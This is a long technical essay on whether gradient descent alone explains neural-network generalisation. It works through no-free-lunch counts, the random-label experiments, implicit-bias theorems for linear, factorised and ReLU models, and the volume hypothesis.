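# Does gradient descent by itself produce good generalisation, or only a solution to the training problems?

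## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and produces an output, such as the label "cat". Each layer multiplies its incoming values by weights, adds the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The plan of layers and connections is called the architecture. Once engineers have chosen it, the weights alone determine which output the network produces for each input.

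Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers collect examples whose correct answers they know, the training set, and choose a training loss: a number that is large when the network's outputs on those examples are far from the correct answers and close to zero when they match. Gradient descent then lowers that number. It starts from small random weights and computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest. It moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats:

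new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step is slow, so most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

A network that was right only about its training set would be useless, since its makers already have those answers. They therefore hold back some examples, the test set, and measure the network's error on them after training. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard definitions for a classifier. The training error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source as the training data wrong. The test error estimates the true risk,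 and the generalisation gap is the difference between the training error and the true risk.

### The argument in steps

Gradient descent uses only the training loss, and lowering that loss does not logically guarantee lower error on other data.

1. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples.
2. In an overparameterised network, one with more weights than it needs to fit its training data, many weight settings bring that loss to zero or nearly so. These are the fitting solutions.
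3. Fitting solutions give different outputs on other inputs. Some are right about nearly all of them, and some are wrong about nearly all.
4. The loss is the same for every fitting solution, so it cannot explain why training ends at one that does well on new inputs. Something besides the loss must explain that.

Inductive bias is the usual name for whatever leads a learning procedure to one solution that fits the training data rather than another. It may come from the architecture, the optimiser or the starting point. The data also matter, because they determine which solutions fit. Among the solutions that fit, those that generalise may so far outnumber those that don't that almost any way of choosing one would work. The architecture, which determines the function each setting of the weights produces, would then explain most of the generalisation, and gradient descent very little.

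Steps 2 and 3 are claims about networks and need proof. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any set of answers for n examples of d numbers each. The construction projects the examples onto a line, so that each lands at its own point, and puts the threshold of one hidden unit just before each point. From left to right, each new point switches on one more unit, whose output weight can be set to give the required answer there without changing the answers at earlier points. Step 3 follows because the answers can be arbitrary. If we add a thousand inputs with wrong labels to the training set, the same construction gives a network that fits the original examples perfectly and gets all thousand added inputs wrong.

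### A count with ten inputs

A small case makes the size of the problem visible. Suppose that only ten inputs exist and that each has a yes-or-no answer, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings. A learner sees the answers for six. The labellings that agree with all six number 2⁴ = 16, and between them they contain every combination of answers for the other four inputs. One labelling gets all four right, four get three right, six get two, four get one, and one gets none. Their average score on the unseen inputs is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. (Over all ten inputs the average is 80%, but only because six of the answers were in the training set.)

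Boopathy (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, proposes a measure of the information a learner needs beyond the training data. It is minus the logarithm of the fraction of data-fitting hypotheses that generalise. If only the fully correct labelling counts as generalising, that fraction is one in sixteen here, and the missing information is 4 bits. The measure requires first choosing which hypotheses to count and how to weight them, and this choice matters a good deal for neural networks.

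The same count gives the no-free-lunch result. If the learner's guess is fixed and the truth ranges over the 16 possibilities, the guess is again fully right once, three-quarters right four times, and so on, with an average of 50%. This average is the same for every guess, and therefore for every learning algorithm. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, the number of targets on which the first has the lower error outside the training set equals the number on which the second does. This remains true when one algorithm is cross-validation, the common practice of choosing the method that predicts held-out data best, and the other chooses the method that predicts them worst.

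Taken at face value, this result would make all of machine learning pointless. The flaw is that it averages over all labellings with equal weight, and nobody has given a good reason to believe in a world where every labelling is equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a similar count, with eight kinds of oatmeal of which six have been tasted. They observe that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the seen answers then carry no information about the unseen ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under a uniform assumption, it is still just as likely to be green tomorrow.

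Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that needs no averaging. Every algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Such an algorithm must therefore have an inductive bias, and that bias has to suit the problems it is applied to. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), how well an algorithm generalises depends on how closely it aligns with the real distribution of targets.

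The 50% figure may not carry over to neural networks, because it counts every labelling equally. A network's weight settings need not be spread evenly over labellings. For example, nine-tenths of the settings that fit the six seen answers might compute the same function. How a network with randomly drawn weights behaves when it happens to fit those answers is therefore a separate question, which researchers have studied under the name Guess and Check.

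### The random-label experiment

The general worry predates modern deep learning. In the early 1990s, Wolpert argued in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that a priori reasoning alone cannot link success on a training set to success off it. He named back-propagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradient, as a method whose use rests on an assumption about the physical world. A reasonable reply was that a network too small to memorise its training set cannot fit arbitrary answers, so a good fit is evidence that it has picked up a real pattern. Classical learning theory makes this precise. If a class of functions has limited capacity, meaning limited flexibility to fit arbitrary labels, then with enough data the training error is probably close to the expected error on new data from the same distribution, for every function in the class at once.

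Zhang and colleagues tested whether that reply was tenable. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 held back. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same optimiser and settings. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The figures below come from runs without explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate additions that favour some solutions over others.

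| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

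The test accuracies for random labels match guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The training accuracies were surprising. Inception, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over the image), memorised all 50,000 random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. Its CIFAR-10 version had 1,649,402 weights. In slides for their 2017 conference presentation, Zhang and colleagues reported that this was 33 weights per training image, compared with 179 for a larger network, Wide ResNet.

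This ruled out the explanation that the network is too small to memorise. It also ruled out the possibility that the architecture could express a memorising function but SGD could never find one, since SGD found one with its settings unchanged. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that, under classical theory, if the functions SGD can reach formed a low-capacity class, a network with high true risk would also have had a high training error. The training error was zero and the true risk was about 90%. Any guarantee that depends only on the architecture and the optimiser, and ignores the labels, has to cover this case, so it cannot bound the gap between training error and true risk below about 90 percentage points.

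The random-label experiment shows that the networks have the capacity for bad solutions and that SGD can use it. But the networks that memorised random labels did not fit the true ones, so they solved a different training problem from the network that generalised well. Other experiments are needed to show whether SGD on correctly labelled images ever ends at a solution that generalises badly.

### Three readings of "by itself"

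People who disagree about whether gradient descent generalises "by itself" are sometimes answering different questions.

Taken most literally, the question is whether minimising the training loss by any means produces good generalisation. The answer is no, as the four steps prove. A lookup table that stores the training answers and returns "no" for everything else has zero training loss. Lattimore and Hutter mention lookup tables because they always fit the training data but tend to predict poorly.

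A more interesting question is whether gradient descent generalises well when run from a standard random start on a standard architecture, without explicit regularisation. The true-label results of Zhang and colleagues are direct evidence on this, and they are mostly favourable. Training with random crops of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%, so the network achieved most of its accuracy without them. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, where the network reached 77.84% with cropping and similar alterations, weight decay and dropout (randomly silencing units during training), and 59.80% with none of them. That is a substantial drop, but 59.80% is still about six hundred times the chance rate.

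It is unclear how much gradient descent contributed to those scores. The fully connected network in the table had slightly more weights than Inception, was trained on the same images with much the same SGD procedure, and also reached zero training error, but it scored 33 points lower on the test set. Part of the difference between fitting solutions that generalise well and those that generalise badly must therefore come from the architecture. The part due to the optimiser and its starting point is called implicit bias. For linear models, this bias is known exactly. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

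Claims that deep learning generalises are usually about the whole training recipe, including the architecture, image augmentation, regularisation penalties, learning-rate schedule and stopping rule. The recipe works on many tasks, but engineers arrived at it by trying variants and keeping those that scored well on held-out data. Some of the selection among solutions therefore happened outside any single training run, so a successful recipe is weak evidence about what gradient descent would do without that selection.

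### Two kinds of generalisation

"New inputs" is ambiguous too. Same-distribution generalisation is accuracy on fresh examples from the source that produced the training data. True risk is defined over that same source, and an ordinary test set is normally a random part of the same collection as the training data. Generalisation to new conditions is behaviour on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as images from a different hospital's scanner or kinds of request that were not in the training set.

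An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows that a learner with the same bias and the same true rule to learn can generalise well or badly, depending on which examples it is trained on. There are sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label of each is its first digit. The learner always picks the simplest rule that fits its training examples. If a coin toss decides which strings it is trained on, it will very likely find the true rule and make no errors. If it is trained on only the first eight strings, every label is 0, so it picks the rule "always 0", which is wrong for all eight of the others. Lattimore and Hutter note that with strings this short, which rule is simplest depends on the language used to write the rules; this difficulty fades in larger examples.

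In the case with bad data, a test set drawn from the first eight strings could not distinguish "always 0" from "copy the first digit", because both score 100% on it. A bias towards simple rules can therefore explain same-distribution generalisation very well but give little indication of which rule a network will follow once conditions change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, likewise lists distribution shift among the topics that raise questions beyond the classical ones of approximation, optimisation and generalisation.

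### What it means that training could have gone otherwise

The claim that something besides the loss picked the solution implies that another solution also fits the training data, that a comparable procedure can reach it, and that its outputs differ on the inputs of interest. The lookup table already shows that such a solution exists, so the main question is whether a comparable procedure can reach one. Comparability is a matter of degree. A run that differs only in its seed, the number that fixes the random initial weights and the order of the examples, is clearly comparable. A run that starts from weights first trained on wrong labels is less so. A run whose training data includes wrong answers for the test images is trained to fail on them, so it shows little more than that such a solution exists.

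One good test score cannot establish any of this. It measures a single solution, and it would be the same whether nearly all solutions that fit the training data were good or only a few were and gradient descent found one of them. The score also does not determine which function the network computes, even on the test set. Two networks that each score 85.75% may misclassify different images, and could then disagree on as much as 28.5% of the test set. The score places no limit on how much they disagree on inputs unlike the test set.

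What can separate the explanations is a comparison that changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

- Change the search. Keep the architecture and the data, and replace gradient descent with a method that uses no gradients, such as drawing random weights until some setting fits. If the resulting networks generalise equally well, the gradient was not needed for it. If they do worse, it contributed something.
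- Change the start. Run the same gradient descent on the same data from larger initial weights, or from weights that already encode a bad solution. A drop in test accuracy at equal training loss shows that the loss and the algorithm together do not fix the outcome.
- Change only the seed. Networks that agree on the test set and differ under new conditions show that the recipe leaves the behaviour there undetermined. Agreement is harder to interpret, since a strong bias common to every run produces it just as well as data that leave no choice.
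- Change the data. Randomise the labels, or remove the examples that tell two candidate rules apart, and see which rule the network adopts. The random-label experiment is of this type.

Such comparisons can identify what determines which solution training selects. A full answer also has to explain why that solution tends to generalise well, which is the point Sterkenburg and colleagues press hardest. Many accounts say that training favours simple functions among those that fit, where "simple" means having small weights, smoothness or a short description, and present this as an instance of Occam's razor. But the classical theorems connect generalisation to the capacity of a whole class of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, and how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. Calling the bias a preference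 for simplicity therefore does not explain its success. The explanation also needs a claim about the data, which could be that the world is simple in the relevant sense, that the way people collect and curate datasets leaves simple patterns in them, or something narrower about the task. Any of these claims could be true in some domains and false in others.

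## Theory: which fitting solution gradient descent selects

For a few simple models, we can calculate exactly which fitting solution gradient descent reaches. The simplest is a linear model with two weights, which multiplies the two numbers in its input by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Suppose its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example exactly. These weights form a line that includes (1, 2), (3, 1), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5).

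### A linear model with one example

Let r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 be the model's error on the example, and let the loss be ½r². The gradient is then r × (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. If the weights start at (0, 0), they can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), which meets the line of fitting solutions at (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the error halves at each step, and the weights pass through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) on the way to (1, 2).

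Of all the fitting solutions, (1, 2) has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Every other fitting solution is (1, 2) plus a nonzero multiple s of (2, −1). These two directions are at right angles, so the squared weights add up to 5 + 5s². Moving the weights in the direction (2, −1) does not change the output for the training example, because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction, and gradient descent never changes the starting weights' component in it. Starting from (2, −1), gradient descent adds (1, 2) and ends at (3, 1), which fits as well as (1, 2) but has twice the sum of squared weights.

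Zhao proves that the same argument works for any number of weights and examples. Each example contributes a multiple of its own input to the gradient, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of the training inputs. Any two fitting solutions differ by a vector at right angles to every training input. Therefore, if gradient descent from zero converges to a fitting solution, it must be the one with the smallest norm. This holds for SGD too, since its steps are also combinations of training inputs. Zhao also shows that the solution found with an explicit penalty on the squared weights approaches this one as the penalty's strength shrinks to zero.

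Whether fitting solutions differ on a new input depends on where that input lies. They all give 10 for (2, 4), because it is a multiple of the training input, but their outputs for (1, 0) differ. The solution reached from zero gives 1. If the true weights are (1, 2), this solution is correct on every input. If the true weights are (5, 0), the correct output for (1, 0) is 5, and the model is badly wrong despite its zero training loss. In general, the examples determine the weights in the directions that their inputs cover, and the starting point determines them in all other directions. When the test inputs lie entirely in covered directions, all fitting solutions do equally well, so the implicit bias makes no difference.

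### The same data with squared weights

Gradient descent reaches a different solution if we write each weight as the square of another number, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and run it on u₁ and u₂ with the same example and loss. The weights can no longer be negative, but (1, 2) still fits the example. From small, equal values of u₁ and u₂, gradient descent instead ends near (0, 2.5).

The gradient is now 2r × u₁ for the first number and 4r × u₂ for the second. Each number changes in proportion to its own size, so its logarithm grows at a rate proportional to its input. The second input is twice the first, so log u₂ grows twice as fast as log u₁. If both start at 0.01, then by the time u₁ has grown tenfold, to 0.1, u₂ has grown a hundredfold, to 1. At that point w₂ is 1 and w₁ is only 0.01. Soon afterwards w₂ fits the example almost alone, r approaches zero and both numbers stop growing. For very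 small steps, the end points are:

| Starting value of u₁ and u₂ | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 |

The limit, (0, 2.5), has the smallest sum of weights of any non-negative fitting solution. Its sum is 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2) and 5 for (5, 0). In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) proved the general version for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. As the equal starting values approach zero, the end point approaches a fitting solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights (the ℓ₁ norm), provided the limit exists and fits the data.

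How small the start has to be depends on the problem. If every weight starts at α, Zhao's analysis implies that gradient flow ends at the non-negative fitting solution that minimises

Σ wᵢ log wᵢ + (log(1/α) − 1) × Σ wᵢ

The second term, which contains the sum of the weights, dominates only when log(1/α) is large, and this logarithm grows slowly as α shrinks. If the training input were (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), starting u₁ and u₂ at 0.01 would give weights of about (1.3, 3.4), neither of which is close to zero.

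A small ℓ₁ norm tends to go with sparsity, meaning most weights are zero or nearly so. This can help greatly when the true weights are also sparse. Zhao cites a standard result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing: if only k of m true weights are non-zero, the least-ℓ₁ solution recovers them from on the order of k log(m/k) random examples, under suitable conditions on the inputs. With 10 non-zero weights out of 10,000, a few hundred examples are enough, whereas the least-ℓ₂ solution from 500 random examples would capture only about 5% of the squared length of the true weight vector.

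Both versions of the two-weight model used gradient descent on the same example with the same loss. They differed only in their parameterisation, the way the adjustable numbers determine the function, but gradient descent selected a different solution in each. In the squared version, the solution also depended on the size of the starting values. Describing the bias of gradient descent without naming the model and the starting point is therefore misleading.

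### Classification and the maximum margin

For classification, engineers usually choose a loss that no finite weights can minimise, such as the logistic loss. With the two labels coded as +1 and −1, the logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the model's output multiplied by the correct label. The model is right when m is positive. If the data are separable, meaning that some linear model classifies every training example correctly, then doubling that model's weights lowers the loss without changing any classification. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction affects the labels the model assigns.

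*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The nearest examples dominate because each example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to e⁻ᵐ. If two examples have m equal to 1 and 2, these values become 10 and 20 once the weights have grown tenfold, and the nearer example's pull is then about 22,000 times the other's. Late in training, the gradient is therefore almost entirely a combination of the nearest examples' inputs. Since the weights grow without limit, these late contributions eventually outweigh the starting point too. Unlike in regression, the final direction is the same for every starting point and every learning rate small enough to converge.

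Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After t steps the weights are approximately ŵ log t, where ŵ points in that direction. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

Soudry and colleagues give this as a reason to keep training after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and tracked its results on held-out images.

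| Epoch | Training error | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The held-out loss rose while the held-out error fell. The theory predicts this, because larger weights make the remaining wrong predictions more confident. The table is weaker evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy, because most of the fall in held-out error came before the training error reached zero, and the last 2,000 epochs lowered it by 0.02 percentage points.

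The solution also depends on the optimiser. Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, reached zero training error on a small two-dimensional dataset but had not converged to the maximum-margin solution after two million epochs.

### Matrix factorisation and low rank

A linear model with several layers multiplies its weight matrices together. Researchers often study such models on matrix completion, the task of filling in a table of numbers from some of its entries. The known entries are the training set and the missing ones are the test set. The known entries don't determine the missing ones without some assumption about the table. A common assumption is that the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows.

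If we run gradient descent directly on the entries of a partly known matrix, starting from zero, it fits the known entries and leaves the missing ones at zero, because the loss does not depend on them. Gunasekar and colleagues instead wrote the matrix as a product, X = UUᵀ, and ran gradient descent on U. A symmetric 50 × 50 matrix has 1,275 independent entries, and in one experiment they tried to recover one of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, each a weighted sum of entries. They made U large enough to place no limit on the rank. Starting near zero and taking small steps, gradient descent on U recovered the matrix well, while gradient descent on X fitted the same measurements but recovered the matrix poorly. When they used a smaller U and built its starting point from that poor solution, gradient descent on U also ended at a poor solution.

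Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, explain the preference for low rank through singular values. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and the singular values give the size of each piece. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In a product of N matrices, each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. For a single matrix the power is 0, so size doesn't affect the rate. For two matrices it is 1, as it was for the squared weights, and small values grow slowly. If one singular value is a hundred times another and the data pull equally on both, it grows 100 times as fast at depth two, about 460 times at depth three and 1,000 times at depth four. When all the values start small, a few become large enough to fit the data while the rest are still close to zero.

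The experiments agree with this. Arora and colleagues filled in the missing entries of random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 using products of two, three and four matrices. None of these products restricted the rank. The products of three and four were much more accurate than the product of two when few entries were known, and all of them did well when many were known.

One candidate for the quantity that gradient descent minimises in all these cases is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which plays the same part for matrices as the ℓ₁ norm does for lists of weights. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on the factors ends at the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm if the steps and the start are small enough. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute (the order of multiplication makes no difference). Arora and colleagues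 found that the same proof covers every depth, even though depth changed the outcome in their experiments. With few known entries, gradient descent reached matrices of lower effective rank and larger nuclear norm than the conjecture predicts.

A counterexample in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) refutes the conjecture. It is a 4 × 4 matrix with six known entries, each equal to 1 or 100. The missing entries can be filled with only 1s and 100s to give a matrix of rank 2 with a nuclear norm of 400. A matrix of rank 1 has to have 10,000 in four of the missing entries, which raises the nuclear norm to 20,002. Gradient flow from an infinitely small start ends at the matrix of rank 1.

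*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) argues against every norm, including the nuclear norm, as an explanation of which solution gradient descent selects. A 2 × 2 matrix shows how every norm can fail. Its top left entry, x, is missing, and the known entries are 0 in the bottom right and 1 in the other two corners. Setting x = 0 fits the known entries and keeps the norm small. The determinant is x times the bottom right entry minus the product of the other two, so it is −1 for every matrix that fits. Suppose the matrix is trained as a product of factors that starts with balanced layers and a positive determinant. Under gradient flow, its singular values then change more slowly as they shrink, so they never reach zero and the determinant never changes sign. If the loss nevertheless approaches zero, the bottom right entry must approach 0 while x grows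 without limit to keep the determinant positive. Every norm then goes to infinity, and the matrix comes ever closer to rank one.

Low rank describes these outcomes better than any norm does, but still only approximately. Arora and colleagues suspect that an accurate account has to describe the whole path of training.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) ask which bias towards particular fitting solutions would be best. They study linear models with more weights than examples, random Gaussian inputs and noisy targets, and consider every solution that fits the data while minimising some convex function of the weights. These include the least-norm and least-ℓ₁ solutions. They calculate the lowest error on new examples that any of these solutions can achieve and, under certain conditions, construct the function that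 achieves it. The best function depends on the number of weights per example, the noise, the spread of the inputs in different directions and the distribution of the true weights. The least-norm solution, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero, is optimal only in a special case.

Varma and Hassibi also discuss an earlier experiment that trained ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. It used mirror descent, a family of algorithms that includes gradient descent and whose members have different known biases in linear models. The version with an ℓ₁ bias, which gave sparse weights, scored worse than SGD. The version with an ℓ₁₀ bias, which penalises the largest weights heavily and so discourages sparsity, scored best. In later tests the ranking varied across models and datasets. Sparse weights are therefore not always preferable, though they worked well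 for compressed sensing.

Another line of work adds a nonlinearity, the ReLU unit, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Earlier work found a set of three training points for which no useful formula describes the solution that gradient descent selects, even with a single ReLU unit. It also showed that gradient descent selects exactly the least-norm solution when all training inputs are at right angles to one another. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study the intermediate case of random inputs with very many coordinates, which are nearly at right angles. They prove that, for models with one or two ReLU units, gradient descent then ends near the least-norm solution without reaching it. When the inputs vary equally in all d directions, the distance between the two solutions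 is proportional to √(n/d) for n examples.

Their theorem needs d to exceed a constant times n². For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each input would have to contain more than 2.5 billion numbers, but a CIFAR-10 image contains only 3,072. The targets can be almost anything, as long as their sizes are neither too large nor too close to zero. They need not be related to the inputs, so the theorem holds even when there is nothing to learn, and it describes only which solution gradient descent selects.

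A third group of results covers training with finite steps instead of infinitely small ones. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, study models in which each weight is a product of several numbers, a deeper version of the squared weights above. In the two-weight example, a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies u₁ by 1.1 and u₂ by 1.2 at the first step. Since 1.2 is slightly less than 1.1², log u₂ grows a little less than twice as fast as log u₁, and the final weights shift. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that both gradient descent and SGD converge in such models if the steps are small enough. The end point is related to a weighted ℓ₁ problem, as though training had begun from a slightly different place. This shift is at most proportional to the step size. An earlier result of this kind required exponentially small steps,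 which would make training impractically slow.

### From a preference to good generalisation

It does not follow from any of these theorems that gradient descent generalises well. Zhao warns explicitly against reading implicit regularisation as a guarantee of this, and Arora and colleagues point out that the idea would be empty if it simply meant "whatever promotes generalisation". One has to describe the preference without looking at test results, and then ask whether it suits the problem. In the two-weight example, it suits some targets and not others:

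| True weights | Correct output for (1, 0) | Output after ordinary descent from zero | Output after descent on squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 1 | 0 |

All three targets produce the same training example. In the last row, the true weights are sparse and the squared version tends towards sparse weights, but with one example it reaches the wrong sparse solution. The match between a method's bias and the true weights therefore has to be fairly specific.

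The preference can also change with the arbitrary choice of units. Suppose we record the second input in units ten times as large, so the training input becomes (1, 0.2). Gradient descent from zero now ends at about (4.81, 0.96) and gives 4.81 for the input (1, 0), where it previously gave 1. This change of units makes the model nearly right if the true weight on the second input is zero, but badly wrong if the true weights in the old units are (1, 2).

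The maximum margin has the same limitation. For a linear classifier trained on two examples, (1, 2) labelled +1 and (−1, −2) labelled −1, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 2). With this direction, the classifier labels the input (1, −1) as −1, which is wrong if the correct label is the sign of the first number.

Theorems connect a small norm or a large margin, relative to the amount of data, to low error on new examples from the same distribution. Gradient descent finds the smallest norm available, but the labels determine how small that is. Random labels also have a least-norm fitting solution, and it predicts new labels no better than chance. So we can explain good generalisation in linear models with two facts: gradient descent selects a solution of small norm, and the target happens to be close to such a solution.

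### How far the proofs are from networks in use

The exact results are for linear models, products of matrices and networks with one or two ReLU units. Many also assume infinitely small steps (gradient flow) and initial weights close to zero. The small-step assumption seems fairly harmless in matrix factorisation, where *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) reports an excellent match between gradient flow and gradient descent with small steps when the initial weights are near zero. But engineers often train with larger steps and larger initial weights, and Gunasekar and colleagues could not characterise the solution in that case.

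For classification, the proofs come somewhat closer to covering real networks. The maximum-margin theorem applies to a deep ReLU network if only one layer is trained, the training loss goes to zero and, after some point, no unit switches on or off for any training example. Soudry and colleagues also describe follow-up work suggesting that gradient descent often heads towards a maximum margin, measured in terms of the weights, in a broader class of models where multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. However, it is unclear in general what a small weight norm implies about the function a nonlinear network computes, and many different solutions can share the same maximum margin.

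These classification results also describe the limit of endless training on data that the model already classifies perfectly. A language model trained only once on most of its text never comes near that limit, and developers usually use a variant of Adam, for which the maximum-margin result can fail. Zhao lists normalisation, depth and data geometry among the other factors that may change the bias, and considers it an open problem to find a description that can predict how real architectures behave.

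## Theory: how a network with random weights that fits the data behaves

Exact results about gradient descent exist for only a few models, because its path through weight space is hard to analyse. Other theorists ignore the path and study how a network behaves when its weights are drawn at random from those that fit the training data.

### Guess and Check and the volume hypothesis

Guess and Check needs a prior over weights, the probability distribution from which we draw random weights before using any data. We draw a full set of weights and compute its training loss. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, we keep the weights. Otherwise, we discard them and draw again. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the weights we keep have the same distribution as a single draw from the posterior, which is the prior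 restricted to weights whose training loss is below the threshold, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one.

A network with a single unit is small enough to work out exactly. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either −1 or +1, and it answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. Suppose the prior draws w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. There are 16 ways to label the four possible inputs, with these probabilities:

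| Functions | Number | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| "Always yes", "always no", and copying or reversing one input | 6 | 10.8% |
| Giving one input pair a different answer from the other three | 8 | 4.4% |
| Testing whether the two inputs are equal, or unequal | 2 | 0% |

Now suppose the training set contains three of the four input pairs, all labelled "yes", and leaves out (−1, −1). Two functions fit this data, "always yes" and "yes unless both inputs are −1". If all functions were equally likely, each of these would have a 50% chance. Guess and Check returns "always yes" 71% of the time, because random weights produce that function 10.8% of the time and the other 4.4% of the time, and 10.8 / (10.8 + 4.4) is 71%.

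In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings of a large network that fit the training data, those that generalise well have far more volume than those that do not. The volume of a set of weight settings is its probability under the posterior. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko write in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that if the hypothesis is correct, one could argue that the architecture is the main source of good generalisation and the implicit bias of SGD is secondary.

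Applying the hypothesis to networks trained in the usual way requires a further assumption, because SGD does not draw weights at random. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) explicitly assume that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the solutions that fit the training data. An optimiser strongly biased towards certain solutions could end in a rare region that generalises unusually badly or unusually well.

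Gradient descent would still be needed to find a solution. A network that guessed evenly among ten classes would fit 30 training examples with probability 10⁻³⁰, so even a tiny training set can make Guess and Check impractical. The hypothesis concerns only how a solution that fits the training data behaves on new inputs.

### Why random weights favour simple functions

The single unit computes "always yes" whenever b is larger than |w₁| + |w₂|. It gives one input pair a different answer from the rest only when the three numbers are more evenly balanced, and fewer weight settings achieve that. Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the same difference in how many weight settings produce each function in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.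 The network can express almost all of them.

They drew up to 10¹⁰ random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common one appeared about once in 89 draws and the thousandth about once in 89,000. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be negligible. The formula is a version of Zipf's law and has no adjustable parameters. Extended to all 2¹²⁸ functions, it implies that their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10¹⁰ draws cannot measure probabilities much smaller than 10⁻¹⁰.

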